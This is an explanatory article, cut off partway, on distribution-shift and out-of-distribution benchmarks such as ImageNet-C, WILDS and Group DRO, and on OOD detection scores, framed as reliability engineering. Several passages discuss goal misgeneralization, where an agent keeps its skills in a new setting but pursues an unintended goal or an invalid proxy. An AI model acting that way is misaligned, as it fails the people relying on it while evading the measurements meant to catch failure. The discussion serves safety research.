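# Distribution-shift and out-of-distribution benchmarks as reliability engineering, and the question of misgeneralized goals

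## What is distribution shift, and what does it mean to treat it as reliability engineering?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine learning system learned from and the data it meets in use. For example, a speech recognizer trained on clean recordings may be used on a noisy street, or a program trained on one hospital's X-rays may be given another's. Performance often falls, and the output may give no warning. From about 2016, researchers built public test suites for the problem. They mostly described their aim in engineering terms, as making systems that keep working outside the laboratory. AI safety researchers added a different concern, that a system in an unfamiliar setting might keep working very well but pursue a goal nobody intended.

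### Training, testing and the one-source assumption

A classifier is a program that receives an input, such as a photograph, and returns one of a fixed set of labels. Developers collect examples with known correct labels, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers on those examples mostly match the labels. The program may do well on these examples only because it has memorized them, so developers keep some examples out of training as a test set. Accuracy is the share of the test set that the classifier labels correctly. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes the whole field as depending on this one trick of splitting the data.

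Testing on held-out data assumes that a system will be used on data from the same source as its training data. If developers shuffle a dataset, train on one half and test on the other, the test accuracy is a fair estimate of accuracy on further data from that source. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. The estimate may not hold for data from other sources, which deployed systems often encounter. A post from the Stanford AI Lab gives the standard example of a diagnostic model that is trained on patients from a few hospitals and then used in many more.

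A benchmark is a dataset with a fixed split and a fixed scoring rule that many groups use to compare results. A leaderboard is the public table that ranks their entries. Both strongly influence what researchers work on, and Hardt calls competitive leaderboard climbing the main way machine learning has advanced. He also lists the usual complaints, including that researchers tune their models to quirks of the test data and that results often transfer badly to the real world. A benchmark for distribution shift partly addresses the second complaint by deliberately drawing the test set from a different source than the training data.

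### Three ways the data can change

One example is the tumour detector in WILDS, a collection of ten distribution-shift datasets. It takes a square image of lymph-node tissue from a microscope slide, 96 pixels on a side, and reports whether the central part contains tumour. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) describes how the data are split. The training set has 302,436 squares from 30 slides at three hospitals. One test set, called "in-distribution", has 33,560 other squares from the same slides. The other, called "out-of-distribution" or OOD, has 85,054 squares from ten slides at a hospital not included in training. The difference in accuracy between the two test sets measures how much worse the detector does at the new hospital.

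Here x is the input and y is the label. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) gives the textbook division of distribution shifts, by what changes and what stays fixed.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(x) changes, but the relation P(y | x) between an input and its label stays the same. For example, the new hospital stains its slides a little more purple. A pathologist would give the same diagnosis, but the detector wasn't trained on slides of that color. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work suggesting that staining is the main source of variation between hospitals in this kind of data.

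In label shift, the class frequencies, P(y), change, while the distribution of inputs within each class, P(x | y), stays the same. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* compares three collections of breast masses. In one hospital's test set, 36 of 78 cases were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at a second hospital and 447 of 449 in a commercial dataset. A model that has learned one of these rates will predict malignancy too often or too rarely on the other collections.

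In concept shift, the relation P(y | x) changes, so the same image now calls for a different label. Castro and colleagues, in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, give the example of health centres that use slightly different grading scales, or employ trainees at one site and senior radiologists at another. A detector may work as well as before and still score badly because the labelling standard has changed. Sometimes the only remedy is to relabel part of the data.

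Real shifts mix these kinds. In the breast-mass study, both the patients' ages and the share of cancers changed. In the tumour benchmark, every set has equal numbers of tumour and normal squares, so class frequencies don't change. Koh and colleagues also divide shifts by source. Domain generalization means doing well on sources absent from training, such as the new hospital. In subpopulation shift, every group was present in training but the proportions change, and the usual score is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

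### Agents and reward

An agent chooses a series of actions, and its actions affect what it observes next. A robot that turns left, for example, will see whatever is down the left corridor. A classifier's answer about one tissue sample, by contrast, has no effect on which sample comes next. For most tasks like the robot's, nobody can write out the right action for every moment, so developers supply a reward, a number computed from what happened, such as one point for each spill cleaned up. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and collects reward, and the training procedure makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. The result is a policy, a mapping from what the agent observes to what it does.

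The reward is the designers' stand-in for what they want, and it can be a poor one. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) presents a set of small test worlds in which a second score, hidden from the agent, measures whether it behaved as its designers intended. The policy can also differ from the reward. Reward shapes the policy during training, but the policy need not contain a copy of it, and it can keep running after the developers switch the reward off. How the agent then behaves in an unfamiliar place depends on what it happened to learn. The tumour detector fails when it gives a square something other than its correct label, in an old hospital or a new one, but when an agent fails, any of several quite different things may have gone wrong.

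### Reliability in other industries

Reliability engineering took shape in the mid-twentieth century, and IEEE's *Reliability* traces it largely to military and aerospace programmes in which unexpected failures of critical hardware were unacceptable. In *Reliability*, a short NASA note, Adams defines reliability as the probability that an item performs its intended function, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. A claim that leaves out any of the four parts is incomplete. His example is an aircraft navigation set with a 0.9991 probability of working as required for the next ten hours of flight, or 9 chances in 10,000 of failing.

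Adams gives a calculation that is directly relevant to benchmark scores. Two manufacturers each sell a product with an average life of 100 hours, and the customer needs it to last 10. The first manufacturer's products fail at a constant rate, so the chance of surviving 10 hours is e^(−10/100), or about 0.905. The second manufacturer's failure times follow a bell curve around 100 hours with a standard deviation of 40. Ten hours is 2.25 standard deviations below the average, so the chance of survival is about 0.988. Although both products have the same average life, the first is nearly eight times as likely to fail within 10 hours.

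Engineers in these industries state the range of conditions in which a system must work and set target failure rates for it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites US aviation's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours as a model for AI. Engineers also want graceful degradation, meaning that a system pushed outside its normal conditions gets worse gradually instead of failing all at once. Finally, they want the system validated. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, uses the international definition of validation: confirmation, by objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements for a specific use.

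Saria and Subbaswamy (2019), in *Tutorial*, a short guide to safe and reliable machine learning, explicitly applied reliability engineering to distribution shift. They adopted its three duties (prevent failures, identify them when they occur, and repair them) and listed a changed environment among the main causes of failure. Their example is a pneumonia detector that performed well on X-rays from its own hospital and significantly worse at two other hospital networks. Prevention then means training a model that still works well under likely shifts. Identification includes OOD detection, which means rejecting the model's answer when an input is too far from the training data.

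A shift benchmark provides only part of the evidence that reliability engineering requires. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) require a definition of failure, a stated operating range and documented evidence, and they say that average benchmark accuracy measures only capability. A model's score at one unfamiliar hospital is evidence about that hospital, but it doesn't include a time period or a failure rate. Applying the score to another hospital also requires an argument that the two are similar.

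### The 2016 agenda

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) treated distribution shift as a cause of accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from poor design. They picked five problems that machine learning researchers could start experimenting on immediately, including robustness to distribution shift.

Many of their examples concern an imaginary cleaning robot. Harsh products that worked on factory floors could do a lot of damage in an office. The robot might also try to wash office pets with soap because it has never seen a pet before. Other examples are closer to existing technology. A speech system trained on clean speech does very badly on noisy speech while reporting high confidence, as several of the authors had seen themselves. A medical classifier might give a wrong diagnosis with such high confidence that no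 human looks at the case. An agent in charge of electricity might overload a grid because it is wrongly confident that some region is short of power.

In nearly all of these cases, Amodei and colleagues worry about misplaced confidence. They want a model trained on one distribution and deployed on another to perform well often, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or request human input. Later benchmarks roughly follow this division, with some measuring accuracy after a shift and others measuring how well a system flags unfamiliar inputs.

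Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that existing methods could guarantee little. If only the inputs have changed, developers can give each training example a weight of p\*(x)/p₀(x), where p₀ is the training distribution and p\* the new one. Examples typical of the new setting then count for more, and developers can estimate performance there without new labels. But the estimate is very unstable unless the two distributions are close. Worse, the method assumes that the relation between input and label hasn't changed, which nobody can check without labels from the new setting, so a system that depends on this assumption can fail silently. Most machine learning systems are implicitly guaranteed to work only if the training and test distributions are identical, which is hard to verify and rarely true. Amodei and colleagues wanted something more like a contract in software engineering, with guarantees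 that hold under weaker conditions and statistical assurances about how often failures will happen. In reliability engineering, these correspond to an operating range and a failure rate.

They did not ask whether the agent's learned goal could itself fail under shift. They sort accidents by where the process went wrong. The designer may have written down the wrong objective, or may have the right one but no practical way to evaluate it often. In the third group, the objective is right, but there is too little data, the data is badly chosen, or the model is too simple. Distribution shift belongs to this group, which they describe as cases where behaviour would be correct "were the system to have perfect beliefs". By that description, the robot washes the cat because it misunderstands its situation, and better beliefs would correct its behaviour. This leaves out an agent that understands the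 office perfectly but has learned a goal other than cleaning it. One could stretch the category to include such an agent, since too little data can also produce a wrong goal, but throughout their section on shift they attribute failures to perception, heuristics and overconfidence.

They come closest to this problem in a different section, on supervising agents with limited feedback. They suggest that an agent that sees its true reward only occasionally should find proxies that predict it, such as visible dirt on the floor, and learn when those proxies are valid. They present this as a useful skill, but in the section on shift they don't discuss what happens when an agent relies on a proxy in a building where it no longer holds.

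Such an agent is unreliable by the engineers' own definition, since it does not perform its intended function. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) place both concerns within safety engineering. They class methods for distribution shift as ways to estimate and improve the reliability of a system's parts, and research on goal misgeneralization, where an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal, as a way to identify hazards. Others set a narrower scope. Rabanser and colleagues exclude value alignment, the match between a system's aims and human values, from their reliability metrics, and Saria and Subbaswamy start from a given specification of desired behaviour and cover only systems that classify or predict. Even if a failure counts as unreliability, existing measurements may not detect it. The tumour detector's accuracy falls when it errs at the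 new hospital, but it is much less clear which measurement would fall for an agent that has kept all its skill and pursues the wrong goal. It is therefore an open question whether existing measurements would catch a wrong goal, as they catch other failures under shift, if researchers applied them to agents.

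## How do ImageNet-C and WILDS score a model under shift?

ImageNet-C and WILDS are two widely used test suites for distribution shift, and both score a model by how well its answers match a fixed answer key. ImageNet-C consists of ordinary photographs that researchers damaged by computer, so they knew exactly what had changed. WILDS uses data from real applications in which the source changed, for example from one hospital to another, and several things had usually changed at once.

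### Fifteen kinds of damage

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, and its standard version has 1,000 labels such as "toucan". Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C from ImageNet's validation images, which developers hold out of training. They wrote programs that damage the images in 15 ways, grouped into four categories. Three kinds of noise imitate effects such as low light and bit errors, and four blurs imitate an out-of-focus lens, frosted glass, a shaking camera and a camera moving quickly toward an object. The weather category has snow, frost, fog and brightness, and the digital category has contrast, stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

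Each kind of damage comes in five severities, which makes 75 corrupted versions of every image. The mildest can be hard to notice, while the harshest nearly destroy the picture. Each version keeps the original's label, since a photograph of a frog in fog still shows a frog. The benchmark therefore tests covariate shift by design, meaning that the inputs change while the correct answers stay the same.

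Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to measure average performance under ordinary image damage. They define corruption robustness as E_c[P(f(c(x)) = y)], the probability that a classifier f still gives the correct label y after a corruption c is applied to an image x, averaged over corruptions. Much robustness research at the time dealt with adversarial examples, where an attacker searches for a small change to an image that will fool a particular classifier. A score against such an attacker measures worst-case performance under small changes, which may have little relation to how well the classifier performs on images corrupted by snow.

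ImageNet-C allows developers to train on ImageNet and any other data, but they should not train on the 15 test corruptions, and they should say so if they do. A network can learn to handle one kind of damage without learning to handle damage in general. In earlier work that Hendrycks and Dietterich cite, networks trained on one type of blur did not handle other types. A developer who trained on the test corruptions would overestimate how well the model handles corruptions absent from its training data. Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied four extra corruptions for tuning, one for each category.

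The rule only works if developers know what is in their training data. This was easy when most of them trained on ImageNet, but many current models learn from huge collections of web images. As Li, Klein and colleagues point out in *LAION-C* (2025), those collections contain many blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures, so most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer out-of-distribution for these models.

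### From 75 error rates to one number

The raw result for a model is a list of 75 error rates, plus its error rate on clean images. An error here means that the model's top answer is wrong. A plain average of the list would be hard to interpret, because some corruptions are much harder than others. AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, gets 56.5% of images wrong when the brightness changes and 92.3% wrong under impulse noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's errors on each corruption by AlexNet's errors on the same corruption. If E(f, c, s) is the error rate of model f on corruption c at severity s, the corruption error is

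CE(f, c) = [E(f, c, 1) + … + E(f, c, 5)] / [E(AlexNet, c, 1) + … + E(AlexNet, c, 5)].

The average of the 15 corruption errors is called the mean corruption error (mCE) and is usually written as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet, the baseline, scores 100 by definition. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any baseline could be used. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) gives the same reason for dividing by the baseline's error. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) calls mCE the established metric for ImageNet-C.

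A model can get a better mCE simply by being better at recognizing objects, even if fog harms it as much as it harmed AlexNet. To separate the two, Hendrycks and Dietterich added a relative corruption error, which first subtracts each model's error on clean images:

Relative CE(f, c) = Σₛ [E(f, c, s) − E(f, clean)] / Σₛ [E(AlexNet, c, s) − E(AlexNet, clean)],

where the sums run over the five severities. The average over the 15 corruptions is the relative mCE. It compares how far two models fall, whereas the mCE compares where they end up.

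An invented case shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose a new model and AlexNet have these error rates, in percent, on clean images and on one corruption:

| | Clean | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 24 | 45 | 55 | 65 | 75 | 85 | 325 |
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 55 | 65 | 75 | 85 | 92 | 372 |

The corruption error is 325/372, or 87%, so the new model scores better than AlexNet. The relative version subtracts each model's clean error five times from its sum, which leaves 325 − 120 = 205 for the new model and 372 − 217.5 = 154.5 for AlexNet. The relative score is 205/154.5, or 133%. The new model makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet at every severity, but corruption lowers its accuracy by a third more percentage points than it lowers AlexNet's.

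The real results had the same pattern in a milder form. ResNet-50, a network from a few years after AlexNet, had a clean error of 23.9%, against AlexNet's 43.5%. Its mCE was 76.7, a clear improvement, but its relative mCE was 105.0. All six of the later networks in the main comparison had a relative mCE above 100, and one reached 123.3. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness in itself had "barely changed" from AlexNet to ResNet. The newer networks made fewer errors on corrupted photographs mainly because they were more accurate overall.

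That conclusion depends on counting the loss in percentage points. Multiplying the published ratios by AlexNet's published error rates gives an average error on corrupted images of about 79% for AlexNet and 61% for ResNet-50. These are increases of roughly 35 and 37 points, which is why ResNet-50's relative score is slightly above 100. As a share of its original accuracy, however, AlexNet lost about 63% of 56.5%, while ResNet-50 lost about 49% of 76.1%, so ResNet-50 is clearly more robust by that measure. Both calculations are legitimate, but an engineer who wants to know how often ResNet-50 will be wrong on these images needs the 61% error rate, not either ratio.

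Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness by weighting each corruption by roughly how often it occurs in the world, but the mCE weights all 15 equally. Even the 61% therefore isn't a failure rate for any particular place. A camera on a foggy coast, for example, will meet a different mix of corruptions. To estimate its failure rate, someone would have to measure that mix and use it to weight the separate error rates, which the benchmark supplies.

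Some methods did improve robustness. DenseNet-121, a network whose layers reuse the outputs of many earlier layers, had a clean error of 25.6%, slightly worse than ResNet-50's, but a better mCE (73.4) and a relative mCE of 92.8. A much larger network, ResNeXt-101, reached an mCE of 62.2 and a relative mCE of 80.1. Training ResNet-50 partly on images repainted in other styles, to make it depend less on texture, lowered its mCE from 76.7 to 69.3. Removing noise from images before classifying them raised the mCE to 82.1, probably because this also removed fine detail from images with other kinds of damage. A test that included only noise might have shown an improvement.

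Hendrycks and Dietterich also released a companion set, ImageNet-P, which measures how stable a model's predictions are. Each short sequence shows an image changing very slightly from frame to frame, for example by tilting or growing, and the score is based on how often the model's top answer changes. On the sequences that change an object's scale, ResNet-18 changed its answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. The score doesn't use the correct labels, so a model that gives the same wrong answer in every frame gets a perfect score.

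### Ten datasets from real applications

A model that is robust to artificial corruptions may not be robust to other shifts. Koh and colleagues cite studies in which models handled image corruptions but not a change of dataset, and one in which a method that helped on a standard vision dataset consistently hurt performance on satellite images. For WILDS, they worked with specialists in each field to find shifts that people had encountered in practice.

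Every data point in WILDS has an input x, a label y and a domain d, which records where the point came from, such as a hospital or a camera. Koh and colleagues model the training distribution as a mixture of domains, Σ q_d P_d, where P_d is the distribution of data within domain d and q_d is that domain's share of the training data. The test distribution mixes domains in different shares. In domain generalization, the test domains don't appear in training, and the usual score is an average over them. In subpopulation shift, every test domain appears in training, though perhaps rarely. Five of the datasets are domain generalization problems, one is a subpopulation shift problem and four combine the two.

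The table gives the scores that Koh and colleagues report for ordinary training. Higher scores are better, and all are percentages except PovertyMap's, which is a correlation.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | What differs at test time | Score | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Animal species in a photo | New cameras | Macro F1 (rare species count as much as common ones) | 47.0 | 31.0 |
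| Camelyon17 | Tumour in a tissue square | New hospital | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| RxRx1 | Genetic treatment of cells | New experimental batches | Accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Laboratory results for a molecule | New molecular structures | Average precision | 34.4 | 27.2 |
| GlobalWheat | Position of wheat heads | New countries | Accuracy | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| CivilComments | Whether a comment is toxic | Focus on the worst group | Worst-group accuracy | 92.2 | 56.0 |
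| FMoW | Land use in a satellite image | Later years, worst region | Accuracy | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| PovertyMap | Wealth of an area | New countries, worse of urban and rural | Correlation | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Amazon | Star rating of a review | New reviewers | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| Py150 | Next item in a line of code | New code repositories | Accuracy on method and class names | 75.4 | 67.9 |

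Two shifts together can do more damage than either alone would suggest. In FMoW, the model does about equally well in all regions when the test images come from the same years as the training images. A gap between regions appears only when the images are from later years, so a developer who tested for region and time separately would have missed it.

### In-distribution compared with what?

The size of a drop depends on the in-distribution score used for comparison. The common practice is to test one model on both its own source and the new one, as with the tumour detector. This can exaggerate the effect of the shift, because the new source may be harder even for a model trained on it. The wheat model trains on European fields, and its test fields are in North America and Australia. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and densely packed heads are harder to tell apart,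 so even a model trained entirely on the test regions might do worse there than the European model does in Europe.

The cleanest remedy is to compare two models on the same test data, one trained on the old source and one on the new. This requires a large labelled training set from the new source, which is usually unavailable, and Koh and colleagues could not do it for any of the ten datasets. As a compromise for four of them, including the wheat data, they replaced part of the training set with data from the test domains and tested on the remaining test data. The resulting wheat model scored 63.3% on the same photographs on which the European model scored 49.6%, so dense wheat does not explain most of the European model's poor performance on them.

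WILDS uses the common practice for iWildCam and Py150, where it does little harm. It divides iWildCam's 323 wildlife cameras at random, so the training and test cameras should be about equally difficult. For OGB-MolPCBA, it follows an earlier benchmark and shuffles all the data.

Camelyon17, the tumour dataset, has only five hospitals, and the accuracies before and after its drop from 93.2% to 70.3% were measured on different hospitals' slides. To check how much of the drop the shift caused, Koh and colleagues moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, recovering about half of the 23-point drop. This is good evidence that the shift caused at least that much, and the true share is probably larger because one slide is very little training data.

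The tumour results also varied a lot between training runs. Koh and colleagues trained the same model ten times, changing only the random numbers used in training, and accuracy at the test hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points. On slides from a fourth hospital, used for choosing between versions of the model, accuracy averaged 84.9% with a standard deviation of 3.1 points. Some runs did well everywhere, but nobody could reliably pick them out using the training and validation data. This matters if the 70.3% average is treated as a reliability figure, because a hospital would install only one model. Koh and colleagues also made the test deliberately hard by choosing the hospital whose slides looked most different from the rest.

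In CivilComments, the two figures come from the same test set of comments on news articles. Koh and colleagues form 16 overlapping groups from the comments, with a toxic and a non-toxic group for each of eight identities that a comment may mention, such as female, Muslim or Black. The model's accuracy is 92.2% on all test comments and 56.0% on its worst group. Splitting each identity by label separates harmless comments wrongly flagged from toxic comments missed. Without the split, a model that flagged harmless comments about Black people and overlooked toxic comments about Christians could have the same accuracy on both identities.

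Part of this gap arises because toxic comments are a minority of the training data, and the model is worse at recognizing them in general. When Koh and colleagues made toxic and non-toxic comments equally frequent in training, accuracy on the worst group rose to 69.2%, while average accuracy fell only to 89.8%. Some of the remaining gap may come from the labels, since people may disagree more often about comments on some groups than on others. Koh and colleagues could not test this directly because some groups have too few comments to train a good model on their own. Comments that mention Black people, for example, make up less than 4% of the training data.

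### Ordinary training and three alternatives

All of the scores so far come from empirical risk minimization, or ERM, the standard way to train a model. A loss function assigns a number to each answer, larger for worse answers, and training adjusts the model f to make the average loss over the n training examples as small as possible:

minimize (1/n) Σᵢ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

ERM doesn't use the domain labels. Koh and colleagues compared it with three methods that do.

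CORAL and IRM (invariant risk minimization) both add a penalty to the average loss. They calculate it from the model's features, the numbers in the network's last layer from which it computes its answer. CORAL's penalty grows when the means and covariances of the features differ between domains. If one hospital's purple stain raises some feature on all its slides, the network can lower the penalty by no longer representing the stain. IRM's penalty grows when the best rule for predicting labels from features differs between domains. Suppose dark purple goes with tumours at one hospital and with healthy tissue at another. The best use of a "dark purple" feature then differs between the two hospitals, so the penalty discourages the network from having that feature. Both methods are used in the hope that what holds across all the training hospitals will also hold at the next one.

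Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimization, replaces the average with a maximum. Training minimizes the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss:

minimize max over groups g of (average loss on group g).

Suppose that 95% of the training data belong to group A and 5% to group B, and that each error counts as a loss of one. The first model is wrong on 2% of A and 40% of B, for an average error of 3.9%. The second is wrong on 6% of A and 10% of B, for an average of 6.2%. ERM selects the first model because its average error is lower, while Group DRO selects the second because its worst-group error is 10% rather than 40%.

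Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, showed that Group DRO can work very well when the groups are known. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, consists of birds cut from photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds are on water and most landbirds are on land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A model trained by ERM was 97.3% accurate on average but only 60.0% on its worst group, because it had partly learned to recognize the background. With Group DRO and early stopping, which ends training before the model fits every example, worst-group accuracy reached 86.0% and average accuracy was 93.2%.

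Group DRO needed early stopping or another limit on how closely the network fits its training data. A large network can learn all its training examples perfectly, including the 56 awkward ones. Its training loss is then near zero in every group, so Group DRO has almost no loss left to reduce in the worst one. On a dataset of celebrity faces, where the rare group was blond men, Group DRO and ERM both scored 41.1% on the worst group under standard settings. With a strong penalty on large network weights, Group DRO scored 86.7% and ERM 37.8%.

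In Waterbirds, the background is a proxy that matches the right answer in most training images but not in a few. Accuracy on each group reveals whether a model relies on the background, but only because Sagawa and colleagues already suspected backgrounds and labelled the groups accordingly. The overall accuracy of 97.3% gave little sign of the problem.

On WILDS, CORAL, IRM and Group DRO mostly failed to beat ordinary training (ERM). David, Kundaje and colleagues summarized the results in their slides, *A Benchmark of in-the-Wild Distribution Shifts*, as "No improvements over ERM!" Koh and colleagues report 28 comparisons with ERM, and the special method had the higher average score in only four. Three of the four were on CivilComments, where Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%. The fourth was on the wildlife photos, where CORAL raised the score from 31.0 to 32.8. Elsewhere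 the methods made little difference or lowered scores substantially. IRM lowered the score on RxRx1 from 29.9% to 8.2%, and CORAL lowered tumour accuracy at the new hospital from 70.3% to 59.5%, although the tumour result is weaker evidence because those scores vary so much between runs.

Even the success on CivilComments came mainly from giving rare kinds of examples more weight and owes little to the special methods. Balancing toxic and non-toxic comments alone gave 69.2%, within a point of Group DRO's 70.0%. The versions of CORAL and IRM in this test also included such balancing, and when Koh and colleagues tuned the strength of the penalties, the weakest setting they tried worked best for both.

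Group DRO did little for domain generalization partly because it minimizes the worst group's loss, which protects a model against any new mixture of the groups it was trained on. A new hospital is not such a mixture, since it may use a stain that none of the training hospitals used. Doing equally well at three training hospitals therefore doesn't guarantee good performance at a fourth. CORAL and IRM do aim at new domains, but they need the training domains to vary in the same ways as the test domain. Another reason, according to Koh and colleagues, is that researchers designed several of these methods for other problems. CORAL, for example, was developed for a setting where developers already have unlabelled data from the new source.

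The comparison was somewhat tilted toward ERM. Koh and colleagues generally chose settings such as the learning rate using ERM and reused them for the other methods, tuning only the penalty strengths in CORAL and IRM. More tuning might have narrowed some of the gaps, but it seems very unlikely that the other methods, which did worse than ERM in 24 of 28 comparisons, would have clearly beaten it. Koh and colleagues hoped that later methods would make better use of the many domains in WILDS. According to the WILDS website, version 2.0 added unlabelled data to eight of the datasets but left the labelled data and scores unchanged, so earlier results remain comparable.

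### What the selection rules left out

Koh and colleagues chose datasets in which the shift was realistic, standard models performed substantially worse under it, and the training data offered some way of learning to handle it. They call this last requirement "potential leverage". It is why the training sets contain several domains with labels for each, such as three hospitals with different stains. It also makes concept shift hard to include, because after doctors change a procedure or the definition of a diagnosis, old data may contain nothing from which a model could learn the new relation between input and label.

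The third criterion excluded several datasets that looked like obvious candidates. One was BDD100K, a collection of car-camera images in which the model had to report which of nine kinds of object, such as buses and traffic lights, were present. A model trained on both day and night images scored 87.1% on a similar mixture and 89.7% on images not taken by day. Moving from New York to California lowered the score by one point. Other researchers had found larger drops on the same images when the model had to locate the objects. Koh and colleagues suspect that the task explains the difference, because at night it is easier to notice that there are tail lights somewhere than to draw an accurate box around the car. Whether a shift "causes a drop" thus depends partly on the task. On Amazon reviews written after 2013, a model trained on reviews up to 2013 scored at most about one point lower than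 a model trained on the later years.

Koh and colleagues also left out New York police records, because distribution shift had not caused the racial disparity they found. The task was to predict whether a pedestrian stopped by police was carrying a weapon. (Koh and colleagues oppose the policy behind these stops and used the data only as an example.) Precision, the share of predicted weapons that were real, was much lower for Black pedestrians than for white ones. But training only on stops of Black pedestrians gave a precision of 0.131, no better than the 0.135 from training on the same number of stops of all pedestrians. Koh and colleagues suggest that the records are noisier for some groups, perhaps because of biased policing.

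These exclusions make sense for a benchmark meant to compare remedies, because a remedy can only reduce a performance drop where there is one. But since the ten datasets were included partly because performance dropped on them, they are not a representative sample of the shifts models face in practice. Their average drop would overstate how much performance typically falls when the data source changes.

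The criterion would also exclude a dataset whose shift changed a system's behaviour in some important way but not its score. Like the New York and California street scenes, that dataset would be classed as having a shift that causes no problem.

The suite also covers a limited range of tasks, which Koh and colleagues describe as classification and regression (predicting a number, such as an area's wealth). Even code completion takes this form, because the model chooses the next item in a line that a person wrote. They note that shifts in weather, location or lighting matter a great deal in robotics, and that a robot trained in simulation may fail in the real world. But most tasks of interest in robotics are difficult to express as classification or regression, and the only robotics data they tested was the street scenes, where the model labels images but does not control a vehicle.

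Finally, Koh and colleagues restricted WILDS to settings in which the data don't depend on the model. In their notation, the test distribution Σ q_d P_d is fixed before anyone runs the model, so every model faces the same examples. A recommendation system doesn't meet this condition, because it influences what its users watch and so what data it receives next. Neither does fraud detection, because criminals adapt to the detector. They call such feedback loops an important area of research but place them outside the benchmark. The same restriction excludes agents. Two cleaning robots with different policies would soon be in different rooms of the same building, so no fixed set of labelled pictures could test both.

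## How is the detection of unfamiliar inputs scored?

ImageNet-C and WILDS assume that every test input has a correct answer that the model could give. In use, a classifier may receive inputs for which all its labels are wrong. A classifier whose only labels are "cat" and "dog", for example, will label an airplane as one or the other. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection aims to identify such inputs so that the system can abstain or refer them to a person. Its benchmarks measure how well a detector separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, whatever label the classifier gives them.

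A detector consists of a scoring function S, which gives each input x a number, and a threshold λ, which turns that number into a decision. If familiar inputs tend to score higher, the system answers when S(x) is at least λ and abstains otherwise. Researchers mostly compare scoring functions and leave the threshold to whoever installs the system.

### Confidence, energy and distance

The simplest scoring function is the classifier's confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection".

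A network's last layer produces one number per label, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits f₁, …, f_K into probabilities that add up to one:

p_i = exp(f_i) / [exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K)].

The baseline score is the largest of these probabilities. Suppose a classifier with three labels gives one photograph the logits 5, 1 and 0, and another the logits 2, 1 and 0. Their scores are about 0.98 and 0.67. With a threshold of 0.9, the system labels the first photograph and abstains on the second.

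Taken alone, these probabilities are poor measures of confidence. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. But real digits usually scored even higher, and the baseline only requires familiar inputs to score higher than unfamiliar ones. Familiar inputs usually did so on most of the vision, language and speech tasks the pair tested.

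Softmax discards some information that might help. Adding 10 to every logit in the first example gives 15, 11 and 10, and the probabilities don't change at all. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the overall size of the logits. In its simplest form, the energy of an input is

E(x) = −log[exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K)],

and low energy counts as familiar. The energy is about −5.02 for the original logits and −15.02 for the larger ones. In a real pair from Liu and colleagues, a familiar photograph and an unfamiliar picture of a house number had confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, which are hard to tell apart, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. Developers can compute the energy for any trained classifier without retraining it.

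Another family of detectors measures how far an input's features in the network are from those of the training data, assuming that unfamiliar inputs land far away. The Mahalanobis method averages the features of each class and measures the distance from a new input to the nearest average. It adjusts for how widely the features usually spread in each direction, which amounts to modelling each class as a bell-shaped distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) doesn't assume that shape and uses the distance to the k-th closest training example instead.

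### Two ways to summarize a detector

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a detector's performance without requiring a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. For example, suppose three familiar inputs score 0.99, 0.95 and 0.70, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.90 and 0.60. The familiar input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. Random guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

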